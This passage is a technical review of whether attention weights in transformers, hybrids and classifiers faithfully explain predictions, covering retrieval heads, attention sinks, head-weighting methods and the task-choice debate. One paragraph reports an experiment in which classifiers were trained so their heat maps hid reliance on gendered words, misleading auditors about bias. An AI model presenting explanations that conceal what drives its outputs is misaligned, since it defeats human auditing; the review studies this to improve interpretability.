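Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that multiplying attention by its gradient improved the ranking in other encoders. The raw weights need more correction in BERT, because many heads have little effect on the output and the weights do not show which ones. However, Eggen and colleagues did not test gradients without attention, so it is unclear how much the weights contribute. They also point out that their measures favour methods based on the output, whereas many of BERT's weights describe relations between words.

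All three of their datasets are single-sequence tasks, so the results cannot show whether BERT's weights are more faithful for inference. Comparing tasks would be difficult in any case, because training choices can change the weights a great deal while accuracy stays almost the same. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, demonstrated this by raising the learning rate of the query and key matrices, which set the weights, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. (Vashisht is not the Vashishth of the earlier experiments.)

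One study trained one-layer transformers to detect hate speech and to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. The learning rate for queries and keys was 30 times the normal rate in the hate speech task and 100 times in the verb task. The study also measured the share of examples in which a large part of the attention fell on words marked as relevant.

| | Hate speech, normal | Hate speech, faster | Verb agreement, normal | Verb agreement, faster |
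|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.7% | 56.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Examples with much attention on relevant words | 0% | 43.5% | 41.7% | 76.9% |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Their explanation is that training can reduce the error by changing either the attention weights or the rest of the network. If the value and output matrices learn quickly, the error becomes small while attention is still spread out, so concentrating it would reduce the error only slightly. In a simplified model, they proved that the strength of the value and output matrices grows in proportion to log t, where t is training time. The strength of the query and key matrices grows in proportion to (log t)² times the ratio of the two learning rates, until attention is nearly all on the relevant words. Sun and Lu had found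 a similar trade-off in simple classifiers, where a word's importance could be encoded in its vector instead of its attention weight.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also tested question answering on SQuAD, using a six-layer text-generating model. With normal training, comprehensiveness was 0.38 and sufficiency was 0.69. Making the queries and keys learn faster improved these to 0.53 and 0.59. Sufficiency was worse than on either single-text task, though we would expect it to be better if attention were more faithful whenever a task relates two texts. But the SQuAD model is deeper and of a different type, and keeping only a few words of a long passage removes far more of the input, so the difference may have little to do with the number of texts.

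## Decoder-only and hybrid language models

Most current language models consist only of a transformer decoder, which predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. One model can classify a review, judge an inference or answer a question about a contract, because the prompt states the task in words and the model continues the text with the answer. This blurs the line between single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks, since even a film review comes with an instruction and the model processes both as one sequence. It is more useful to distinguish tasks by where the answer comes from. The model has to get a contract's delivery date from the prompt, but it can name the capital of France using its parameters, the numbers set during training.

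### Heads that copy from the prompt

A small share of attention heads seems to do most of the fetching. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. Each time the model produced a token from the needle, they checked whether a head's largest weight fell on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is

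score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head counted as a retrieval head if its score, averaged over about 600 tests per model, was above 0.1. Across four model families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

When they disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random other heads did much less damage. In one Mistral model, disabling retrieval heads also lowered F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On exam questions and maths problems, it made little difference when the model answered directly, but a large difference when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. (A model of this size probably solves few maths problems without reasoning,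 so it had little accuracy to lose there.)

For copied answers, the attention weights of retrieval heads are nearly faithful. The largest weight falls on the token that the model produces, and the model usually can't find that token without these heads. Their weights also differ between two kinds of error. The heads focused on the wrong passage when the model copied from it, but attended mostly to the first token of the prompt when the model invented an answer. A heat map averaged over all heads would hide these patterns.

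The score detects only literal copying, so it misses heads that fetch information the model then paraphrases. *DySCO* (2026) uses a broader selection method, QRHead, which picks heads by how much attention passes between the question and the context in realistic tasks.

Other researchers have used retrieval heads to improve models. *DeCoRe* (2024) disables them to get an unreliable copy of a model, then penalises outputs that resemble the copy's. In one example, disabling 10 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made it give a false answer to a question about a supplied passage. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the answers of such a copy as bad examples in training. Training this way gave better overall results on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens than using a copy with other, randomly chosen heads disabled. Neither method tests whether the heads' weights are faithful.

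### Attention sinks

Language models often attend to the first token even when they are working normally. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B receives 0.708 of the attention on average. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it is usually a start-of-text marker with no content. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and a sink can receive the leftover weight, as the near-zero end markers do in translation models.

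Attention sinks make raw weights hard to read. If the first token of a 500-token prompt receives an average weight of 0.708, the other 499 tokens average about 0.0006 each. Omitting the sink from the heat map and rescaling the other weights makes them readable, but a head that puts 0.99 of its weight on the sink then looks as decisive as one that puts 0.2 there.

Cunningham and Cirone propose a measure that also takes the value vectors into account. If vⱼ is the value vector of token j after the head's output transformation, and o is the sum that the layer passes on, the contribution of token j is

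cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o)

The contributions sum to 1, but a token whose vector points against the output makes a negative contribution. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a sink with the value vector (−0.2, 0), and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two words with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). The output is (0.26, 0.1), and the contributions are −0.47, 1.34 and 0.13. The sink has the largest weight but reduces the output, most of which comes from the word with a weight of 0.2.

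In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's average contribution was 0.142, a fifth of the attention it received. Attention weights were more informative for later tokens, where they explained 45% of the variance in contributions on their own and 83% when multiplied by the cosine.

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contributions also identify important tokens better. They ranked the tokens at each layer, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. They compared four rankings in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector helped, and including its direction helped most. On exam questions and other tasks, the models also stayed accurate for longer when they used the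 contribution ranking to choose which tokens to remove.

The main experiment protects the sinks from removal, which affects the result. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, the attention ranking put them first and the models collapsed immediately. Greater damage normally means a better ranking in this test, so raw attention would have scored best. They reasonably call this a distortion, because people read heat maps to learn which words mattered. But the sinks do matter to the network. Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero steadily worsened LLaMA's predictions, apparently because this vector cancels the small unwanted contributions of many other tokens.

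Contribution weights don't undo context mixing either. They describe the vectors that one layer adds up, and the removal test deletes those vectors instead of words.

### Adding attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to change models' behaviour by redirecting attention. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation work like relay stations, carrying information along a sentence. If so, giving these function tokens more attention should help a model use distant context. They added a constant to the attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer:

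A′ = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B)

B is δ for function tokens and 0 for all others. At δ = 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). The absolute increases were small, at 0.0018 and 0.0027.

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement (0.33 points at best) |
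| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by up to 2.82 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.53 at long ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's computation without controlling it, but their experiment is too weak to establish this. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the lack of improvement matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. The LLaMA results come from two random samples each. Dangal and Shakya express the effects in points of "degradation", which their formula defines as the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how far the figures reflect the models' predictions. Finally, an intervention can change many individual outputs without improving them on average, so an experiment would have to find that the outputs stayed the same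 to show that the weights are unfaithful.

They also tested whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are worse at retrieval. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the correct name above the other three, so chance accuracy was 25%.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first at 80 tokens |
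|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

OPT loses less attention than LLaMA and retrieves more names, which is what the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the comparison goes against that prediction. LLaMA's own results support their view better, since its score rose from 35.5% at 10 tokens to 58.5% at 80 while its attention fell. But the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

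In a further experiment, they inserted commas between neighbouring content words to imitate clause boundaries. At 80 tokens, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while random words inserted at random places lowered it by 0.029. They infer that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. This may be right, but the commas differed from the random words in where they were placed as well as in type.

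### Sentiment, inference and topic in the same models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared tasks within the same models. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for a full review, 0.72 for the kept words and 0.50 for an empty text, the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Retention is also calculated for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attention ranking beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

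They either deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with tokens from other examples. The table gives attention's win rate with deletion and then with replacement. e-SNLI is a version of the SNLI inference dataset. The last row is the average of the seven models.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
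| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
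| Average | 57.2 / 53.1 | 68.8 / 74.5 | 73.5 / 65.8 | 56.4 / 54.3 |

Attention does best on inference with deletion and on IMDB, which consists of single texts, with replacement. The two sentiment datasets differ by 12 to 21 points, more than IMDB differs from inference. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, changing only the removal method moves the win rate from 86.4%, far better than random, to 42.6%, worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and trusting a result only when the two methods agree, as they do for Qwen on inference.

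LFM2, a model designed for efficiency, scores about 66% on inference and close to chance on sentiment with both methods. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that efficient architectures give up general faithfulness for ability at particular tasks. One model is too little evidence for this claim, and Llama 3.1, which isn't built for efficiency, has an even larger gap between sentiment and inference under deletion. The inference result also applies only to attention, and when Basu and Chakraborty ranked LFM2's tokens by gradients instead, the win rate on e-SNLI was 45.3%.

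The win rate for attention also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions of the SST-2 prompt, GPT-2's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%, a wider spread than that between the averages for the four tasks. On e-SNLI, GPT-2's accuracy was only 31% to 34%, about chance for three labels, but the win rate for attention reached 95.5% with one prompt. Attention can therefore identify the words behind a model's answers even when the model's accuracy is near chance.

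### Similar attention, different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether models with similar attention maps reach their answers in similar ways. Using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They calculated r², the share of the variation in one quantity that another explains, for pairs of models. The table gives medians for five open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

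| Comparison between two models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Predictions | 0.650 |
| Effects of deleting each sentence | 0.399 |
| Attention in one model, deletion effects in the other | 0.005 |

The models distribute their attention almost identically, although they often depend on different sentences. Attention sinks may explain part of this agreement. The sentence containing the first token probably gets a lot of attention in every model, which would produce a high r² even if the models processed the passage differently.

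The last figure exaggerates how unfaithful attention is. The formula uses signed deletion effects, so a sentence that supports "yes" and one that supports "no" have effects with opposite signs, while attention weights are never negative. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if a model attended strongly to both sentences and depended on both. The comparison is also between different models, so it does not directly measure whether a model's attention is faithful to its own output.

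Deletion itself transferred better between models. Chlenski and colleagues used deletions in one Qwen model to predict which passage sentence would affect OpenAI's GPT-4o most. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the prediction was correct 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. It was correct 47% of the time in the other prompts.

### Learning which heads to trust

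Averaging all the heads gives retrieval heads the same influence as heads that mostly attend to a sink. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a passage s in the prompt as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients θₕ, they delete random parts of many training prompts, measure how much less probable the original answer becomes, and fit the scores to predict these changes. This happens once per model. After that, attributing a new answer requires only the attention weights that the model computes anyway.

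Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.30 and passage B 0.05, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. In a plain average, B scores 0.325 and A scores 0.20. If deletions show that only the first head is a good guide, the heads might get coefficients of 1 and 0.1, and A would then score 0.31 and B 0.11.

In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances that appear in the answer, while two heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated parts of the match report. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 about as reliable as methods that run new deletions for every answer, with several times less computation. AT2 worked even where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. They also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, by using AT2 to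 remove unimportant text from prompts.

Attention weights can contain enough information for a good attribution even when the usual heat map does not. AT2's faithfulness comes from the deletions used to fit its coefficients, and it shares their weaknesses. It treats each passage as contributing independently, which works poorly if two passages state the same fact. Each head's fixed coefficient also reflects how useful the head is on average, and the head may behave differently on an unusual prompt.

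### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Attention requires a lot of computation for long prompts because the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Many recent models therefore use attention in only some of their layers. The others are often state-space layers, which process tokens in order and use each one to update a fixed-size summary, much as an LSTM does. These layers have no softmax weights to plot as a heat map, and they can't access earlier tokens individually.

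Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three hybrid models, Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. All three then scored 0% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Without attention, Jamba lost 6.6 points on GLUE, which includes sentiment and inference tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Keeping only the 15% or so of heads with the most concentrated weights preserved nearly perfect retrieval and limited the loss on MMLU to 6 points.

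Michalak and Abreu conclude that attention in these models specialises in retrieval. The MMLU result fits this only if exam questions also require a good deal of retrieval, which they may, since the model has to match its answer to a lettered option in the prompt. But Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads, which copy text, barely affected direct answers on MMLU, so other heads probably matter there too.

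They also altered the smaller RecurrentGemma's weights while it was writing its answer, leaving its processing of the prompt unchanged.

| Weights while the model writes | Score on the needle test |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Original weights on the needle, zero elsewhere | 85.7% |
| Zero on the needle, unchanged elsewhere | 3.7% |
| Equal weights on the needle, zero elsewhere | 3.7% |

Attention to the needle is necessary, but most of the other attention seems to interfere. Giving all the tokens in the needle equal weight is as harmful as giving them none, probably because copying a sentence requires the next word at each step, which an average of the whole sentence doesn't provide. Michalak and Abreu noticed that the largest weight fell on the token the model had to produce next. They caution that they had not thoroughly studied their method of equalising the weights before using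 it.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses this concentration to convert a transformer into a hybrid, keeping the individual heads that matter for retrieval and replacing the rest with state-space layers. Because attention handles retrieval, the state-space layers can keep a smaller running summary, and the resulting models need five to six times less memory than other hybrids.

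Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) showed in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that the recurrent layers still take part in retrieval. They tested hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families, whose recurrent layers include linear attention, which also keeps a fixed-size summary and has no softmax weights. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value for one of the keys. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even though every attention layer was intact. Michalak and Abreu's claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore too strong.

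In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrieval first appears at one attention layer. Zeng and colleagues removed the output of the three recurrent layers just before it. The attention layer's weight on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers retrieved the pair instead. The model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative roughly halved. In the smallest Qwen model, the same kind of removal cut accuracy to 13%.

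They also ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of those three recurrent layers at the last token from the first prompt to the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question, and the attention layer's weight moved to the matching pair. This joint change is good evidence that the weight reflects what the model retrieves. But when only the weight changed, the answer stayed the same, so a heat map of this layer alone can't show whether the model depended on it.

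In a last test of what the recurrent layers contribute, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention weights using either queries or keys from a run without those three layers. The correct pair still got the most attention in every prompt with the altered keys, but in only about half of the prompts with the altered queries. The recurrent layers thus determine which pair to look for, and attention locates it. As with the bAbI stories, a heat map shows only the locating step.

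## Does the choice of text classification explain the negative results?

The 2019 studies that began the dispute over attention heat maps relied mainly on text classifiers. Vashishth and colleagues objected that these models depend least on learned attention weights, so the results may not apply to inference, question answering or translation. The objection is partly right, but it does not establish whether the weights are faithful in tasks that depend on them.

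### Why the first studies chose classification

Jain and Wallace picked classification, inference and question answering as typical uses of attention. They acknowledged that attention was perhaps most common in translation, but left translation for future work because they had the impression that researchers did not usually emphasise interpretability there. This reasoning is a little odd, since Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention with heat maps of translated sentences.

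Serrano and Smith tested only classifiers with five or ten labels, partly because explaining text classification was already a popular topic in interpretability research. Their method also required a small set of labels, because they erased positions until the decision changed, which is informative only if decisions are reasonably hard to change. A translator chooses among thousands of words, many of them near synonyms, so they feared that "almost anything might flip the decision". To extend the test to translation, they would first have needed to decide how large a change in the output counts as a different decision.

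This fear was somewhat exaggerated. When Moradi and colleagues later erased the largest attention weight in a translation model, most content words changed but about half of the function words did not. Whether a decision changes is therefore informative in translation too, although a switch from "accessible" to "available" counts the same as a switch to an unrelated word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter narrowed the choice further to binary classification, partly to keep their paper succinct, and left question answering and translation for future work.

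### The argument

The case against generalising from classification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The studies that found attention weights unfaithful tested them on single-sequence classification.
2. Classifiers do almost as well on these tasks without learned weights.
3. A model that does not need its attention weights cannot show whether attention explains predictions.
4. The negative results therefore do not carry over to tasks that need attention.

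Wiegreffe and Pinter put the third premise most bluntly when they write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They applied it one dataset at a time, whereas Vashishth and colleagues applied it to single-sequence tasks as a class. Bastings and Filippova are more cautious, writing under the heading "Was the right task analyzed?" that findings from text classification "may not generalize to tasks where attention is a crucial component".

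Vashishth and colleagues make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. They first argue that conclusions about the interpretability of attention in classifiers may be inaccurate, because attention hardly affects a classifier's accuracy. Later they argue that a classifier's attention weights are only a gate and do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction, which is itself a negative conclusion about interpretability. If the 2019 tests were uninformative, nobody yet knows whether a classifier's weights are faithful. If the weights are only a gate, the negative results were correct for classifiers and the mistake was to generalise them.

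### Which tasks the negative studies covered

Serrano and Smith tested only single-sequence classification, but Jain and Wallace's results were no better on the five of their twelve datasets that relate two texts (SNLI, the CNN questions and the three bAbI tasks). Agreement with gradients was lower on question answering than on most of the classification datasets, and very different weights still often gave almost the same output.

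The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they look. When searching for alternative attention weights, Jain and Wallace allowed a larger change in the output for question answering than for text classification, because question answering has more possible answers.

Other researchers have since found negative results on tasks with two texts. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes work by Thorne and colleagues (2019) on natural language inference. In that work, LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, gave good explanations of a network, but the network's own attention did not.

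Both original studies also used recurrent encoders, at least for their main results, and the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported varied more with the encoder than with the task.

### Are unneeded weights a fair test?

The premise that classifiers do not need learned weights holds for most of the datasets but not for the diabetes records. It is also hard to use as a rule for excluding datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the baseball and hockey messages, where equal weights lowered F1 by 0.008, but kept the SST sentences, where equal weights lowered it by 0.009. They called SST borderline and justified keeping it after finding that networks trained from different random starting points gave its sentences similar weights.

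That finding is also a reason not to exclude such datasets. If repeated training produces similar weights on a task that barely needs them, the weights are not arbitrary, so there is something for a faithfulness test to measure.

"Need" is also ambiguous, because a trained classifier, like the one for film reviews, can depend on attention weights that its task hardly requires. A heat map describes one trained model, so it matters to the reader whether that model uses its weights, not whether another model could do the task without them.

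If a classifier gives the same output whatever its attention weights are, shuffling them will change nothing, and this is not evidence about attention in a translator. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that such a classifier cannot show whether attention in general explains predictions. But the test does show that this classifier's own heat map is unfaithful, which anyone using the map needs to know.

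People do use attention maps in practice. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite a 2018 system by Mullenbach and colleagues that assigns medical codes to clinical notes and uses attention to explain its choices. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, reports that people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, despite doubts about them.

In an experiment described by Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers on gender-biased data, where the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalised attention to those words. The models kept using the words, but the heat maps no longer showed them, which misled people into believing that the models were unbiased. Failure on text classification therefore matters in its own right, at least to someone auditing a classifier for bias. Ordinary training has no such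 penalty, so the experiment does not show how often attention weights hide such words by accident.

### Are necessary weights faithful?

Even if the negative results applied only to classification, attention might still be unfaithful in other tasks. If attention weights don't explain predictions when a model doesn't need attention, it does not follow that they explain predictions when it does. Yet Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights are interpretable, and correlate with importance, when they are essential to the prediction.

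Negative results also occur in translation, so the choice of text classification can't fully explain them. Making all the attention weights equal ruins a translation model's output, but about half of the words that Moradi and colleagues examined stayed the same under at least one drastic change to the attention weights used to generate them.

The rival networks of Wiegreffe and Pinter are a further check, because the diabetes task depends more on attention than the others do. For each dataset, the table shows the rival with the highest F1 among those whose weights differed from the original network's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4 (the maximum is about 0.69).

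| Dataset | F1, original network | F1, rival | Divergence between their weights | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.41 | 0.014 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.51 | 0.036 |

The rival model for the diabetes task performs as well as the original with quite different attention weights. A rival trained only to copy the original's outputs already differed from them by 0.012, and forcing the weights to change added almost nothing to that difference. However, about 80% of the test records are negative, and the weights for those records vary widely between training runs anyway. On the positive records, where the weights matter most, changing the weights made the rival's outputs diverge more from the original's.

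A more direct test requires a task where researchers know which part of the input determines the label. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) began with image captioning, where each word depends on a different part of the picture, much as in translation. It compared the attention for words such as "dog" with boxes people had drawn around the objects. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for 20 patches chosen at random from the picture's 196.

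This comparison overstates how well the learned weights match the objects, because a heat map spread evenly over the picture also overlaps a large box. With equal weights, the cosine is the square root of the box's share of the picture, which is 0.54 for a box that covers 29% of it. Keeping only the 20 patches with the most attention gives a fairer comparison, and their cosine was 0.43. The learned weights match the objects better than chance, but the result does not show what the choice of word depended on.

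Pandey and colleagues therefore designed an artificial task, selective dependence classification. Each input has m segments. One of them, the foreground segment, determines the label, and the rest are background. The training data give the label but not the position of the foreground segment. A focus network f scores each segment separately, and a classification network g receives only the weighted sum:

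α = softmax(f(x₁), …, f(x_m))

prediction = softmax(g(Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ))

This network has no context mixing and no alternative path, so neither can explain any misleading weights. In toy versions with nine segments, networks reached 100% accuracy even though the foreground segment had the highest score in only about 70% of inputs.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each input has nine tiles, one of which shows a car, a plane or a bird. The focus network gives cars and planes a score of 5, background tiles 2 and birds 0. A car or plane then gets 0.72 of the weight. In an input with a bird, the bird gets 0.02 and each background tile 0.12, so the classifier receives almost pure background. The classifier can still be right every time by answering "bird" whenever it receives no car or plane.

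Equal weights would reduce the car's share to 0.11, and the classifier would probably label the car a bird. So this network needs its learned weights to classify cars correctly, but its heat maps for birds highlight everything except the bird.

Pandey and colleagues found other ways that a network can be accurate while focusing on the wrong segments. In one, a linear focus network could not separate foreground from background at all, and the classifier learned to compensate. In another, the classifier was powerful enough to find the label in an unweighted average of the segments. This second case is not evidence about weights that a network needs, since this network could have done without learned ones.

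They also built mosaics of nine small photographs, one of which, the foreground, showed a car, plane or bird. Accuracy was 95.0%, but the foreground photograph had the largest weight in only 79.8% of mosaics. At least 15% of the mosaics were therefore labelled correctly even though the largest weight was on the wrong photograph. Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the 79.8% to 91.4% at about the same accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the network averaged features from a deeper layer instead of the images (85.5% for sparsemax and 86.2% for softmax).

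In these experiments, focus is correct when attention falls on the segment that determines the true label, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. In the bird example, the output depends on the absence of a car or plane from all nine tiles, and the weights accurately show that the classifier received background. But anyone looking at the map would take the highlighted background as evidence for "bird", even though swapping one background tile for another would not change the output.

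Text classifiers can fail in a similar way. Bibal and colleagues describe what Bai and colleagues (2021) call combinatorial shortcuts. If researchers add the same meaningless tokens to every document, a network may learn to attend to one of them for positive labels and another for negative ones, so that the choice of token encodes the label. Equal weights would remove that signal, so the network would depend on its learned weights even though they highlight uninformative tokens.

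### When a heat map is assumed to be faithful

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention helps people on tasks where it tracks importance. They chose the task of classifying bird photographs, citing earlier evidence that heat maps correlate with importance for images. They assigned 180 people with no background in machine learning to nine groups. One group saw only the model's predictions, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation.

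The participants then guessed which images the model would classify correctly. Those who had seen heat maps did not differ significantly from those who had seen no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation helped. One showed how much a concept such as "striped" affected the prediction, and the other showed what change to the image would have changed the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

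Despite the title, the study did not test attention weights. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention layer, and the heat maps came from five methods that estimate importance by using gradients, altering inputs or tracing the output back through the network. Bastings and Filippova recommend such methods as a replacement for attention. If anything, the study is evidence against giving these maps to people without training, though Bastings and Filippova had model developers in mind. The study also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a perfectly faithful map can still be useless to the person looking at it.

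Bastings and Filippova's case for these methods, which they call saliency methods, does not depend on the task. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, after any context mixing, while saliency methods usually follow the whole path from input to output. They add that Ding and colleagues (2019) found that saliency gave better word alignments than attention even in translation. Better alignment is not the same as greater faithfulness, but the argument about the whole path applies to any network that mixes context. So they accept that classification may have been the wrong test, but they see no reason to go back to using attention as an explanation for the tasks that need it.

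### How later papers describe the debate

Bibal and colleagues keep the distinction between tasks and largely repeat Vashishth and colleagues' conclusion. They also suggest that attention explains syntactic tasks well, since some heads in BERT and GPT-2 consistently link verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners. They class this as a global explanation, which describes what a model generally does. The dispute is mostly about local explanations, which account for a particular prediction.

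Their overview also shows that the choice of task changed little after the objection. Of the 22 studies for which they list a task, 15 include classification of single texts, five include inference or question answering, and two include translation. They complain that most studies use only one or two tasks, and that differences in architecture and word vectors make the results hard to compare.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) also keeps the distinction, describes the debate as unresolved, and concludes that attention offers no guarantees across tasks. But it states that the three main studies of 2019, including Jain and Wallace's, each tested a single type of task, although its own example, the question "Where is Sandra?", comes from Jain and Wallace's question-answering experiments.

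More recent papers tend to drop the distinction between tasks. Eggen and colleagues mention the dispute without referring to tasks, as does *In Transformer We Trust?*, which treats the doubts about raw attention as general. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes Serrano and Smith's experiments as covering several tasks, although all four of their datasets were for text classification. It also reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", but Serrano and Smith in fact found that erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one.

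Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, tested networks with one or two attention layers and no self-attention. Both pairs warned that other forms of attention might give different results, and Serrano and Smith named self-attention as an example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless presents the negative results as a critique of attention maps in transformers.
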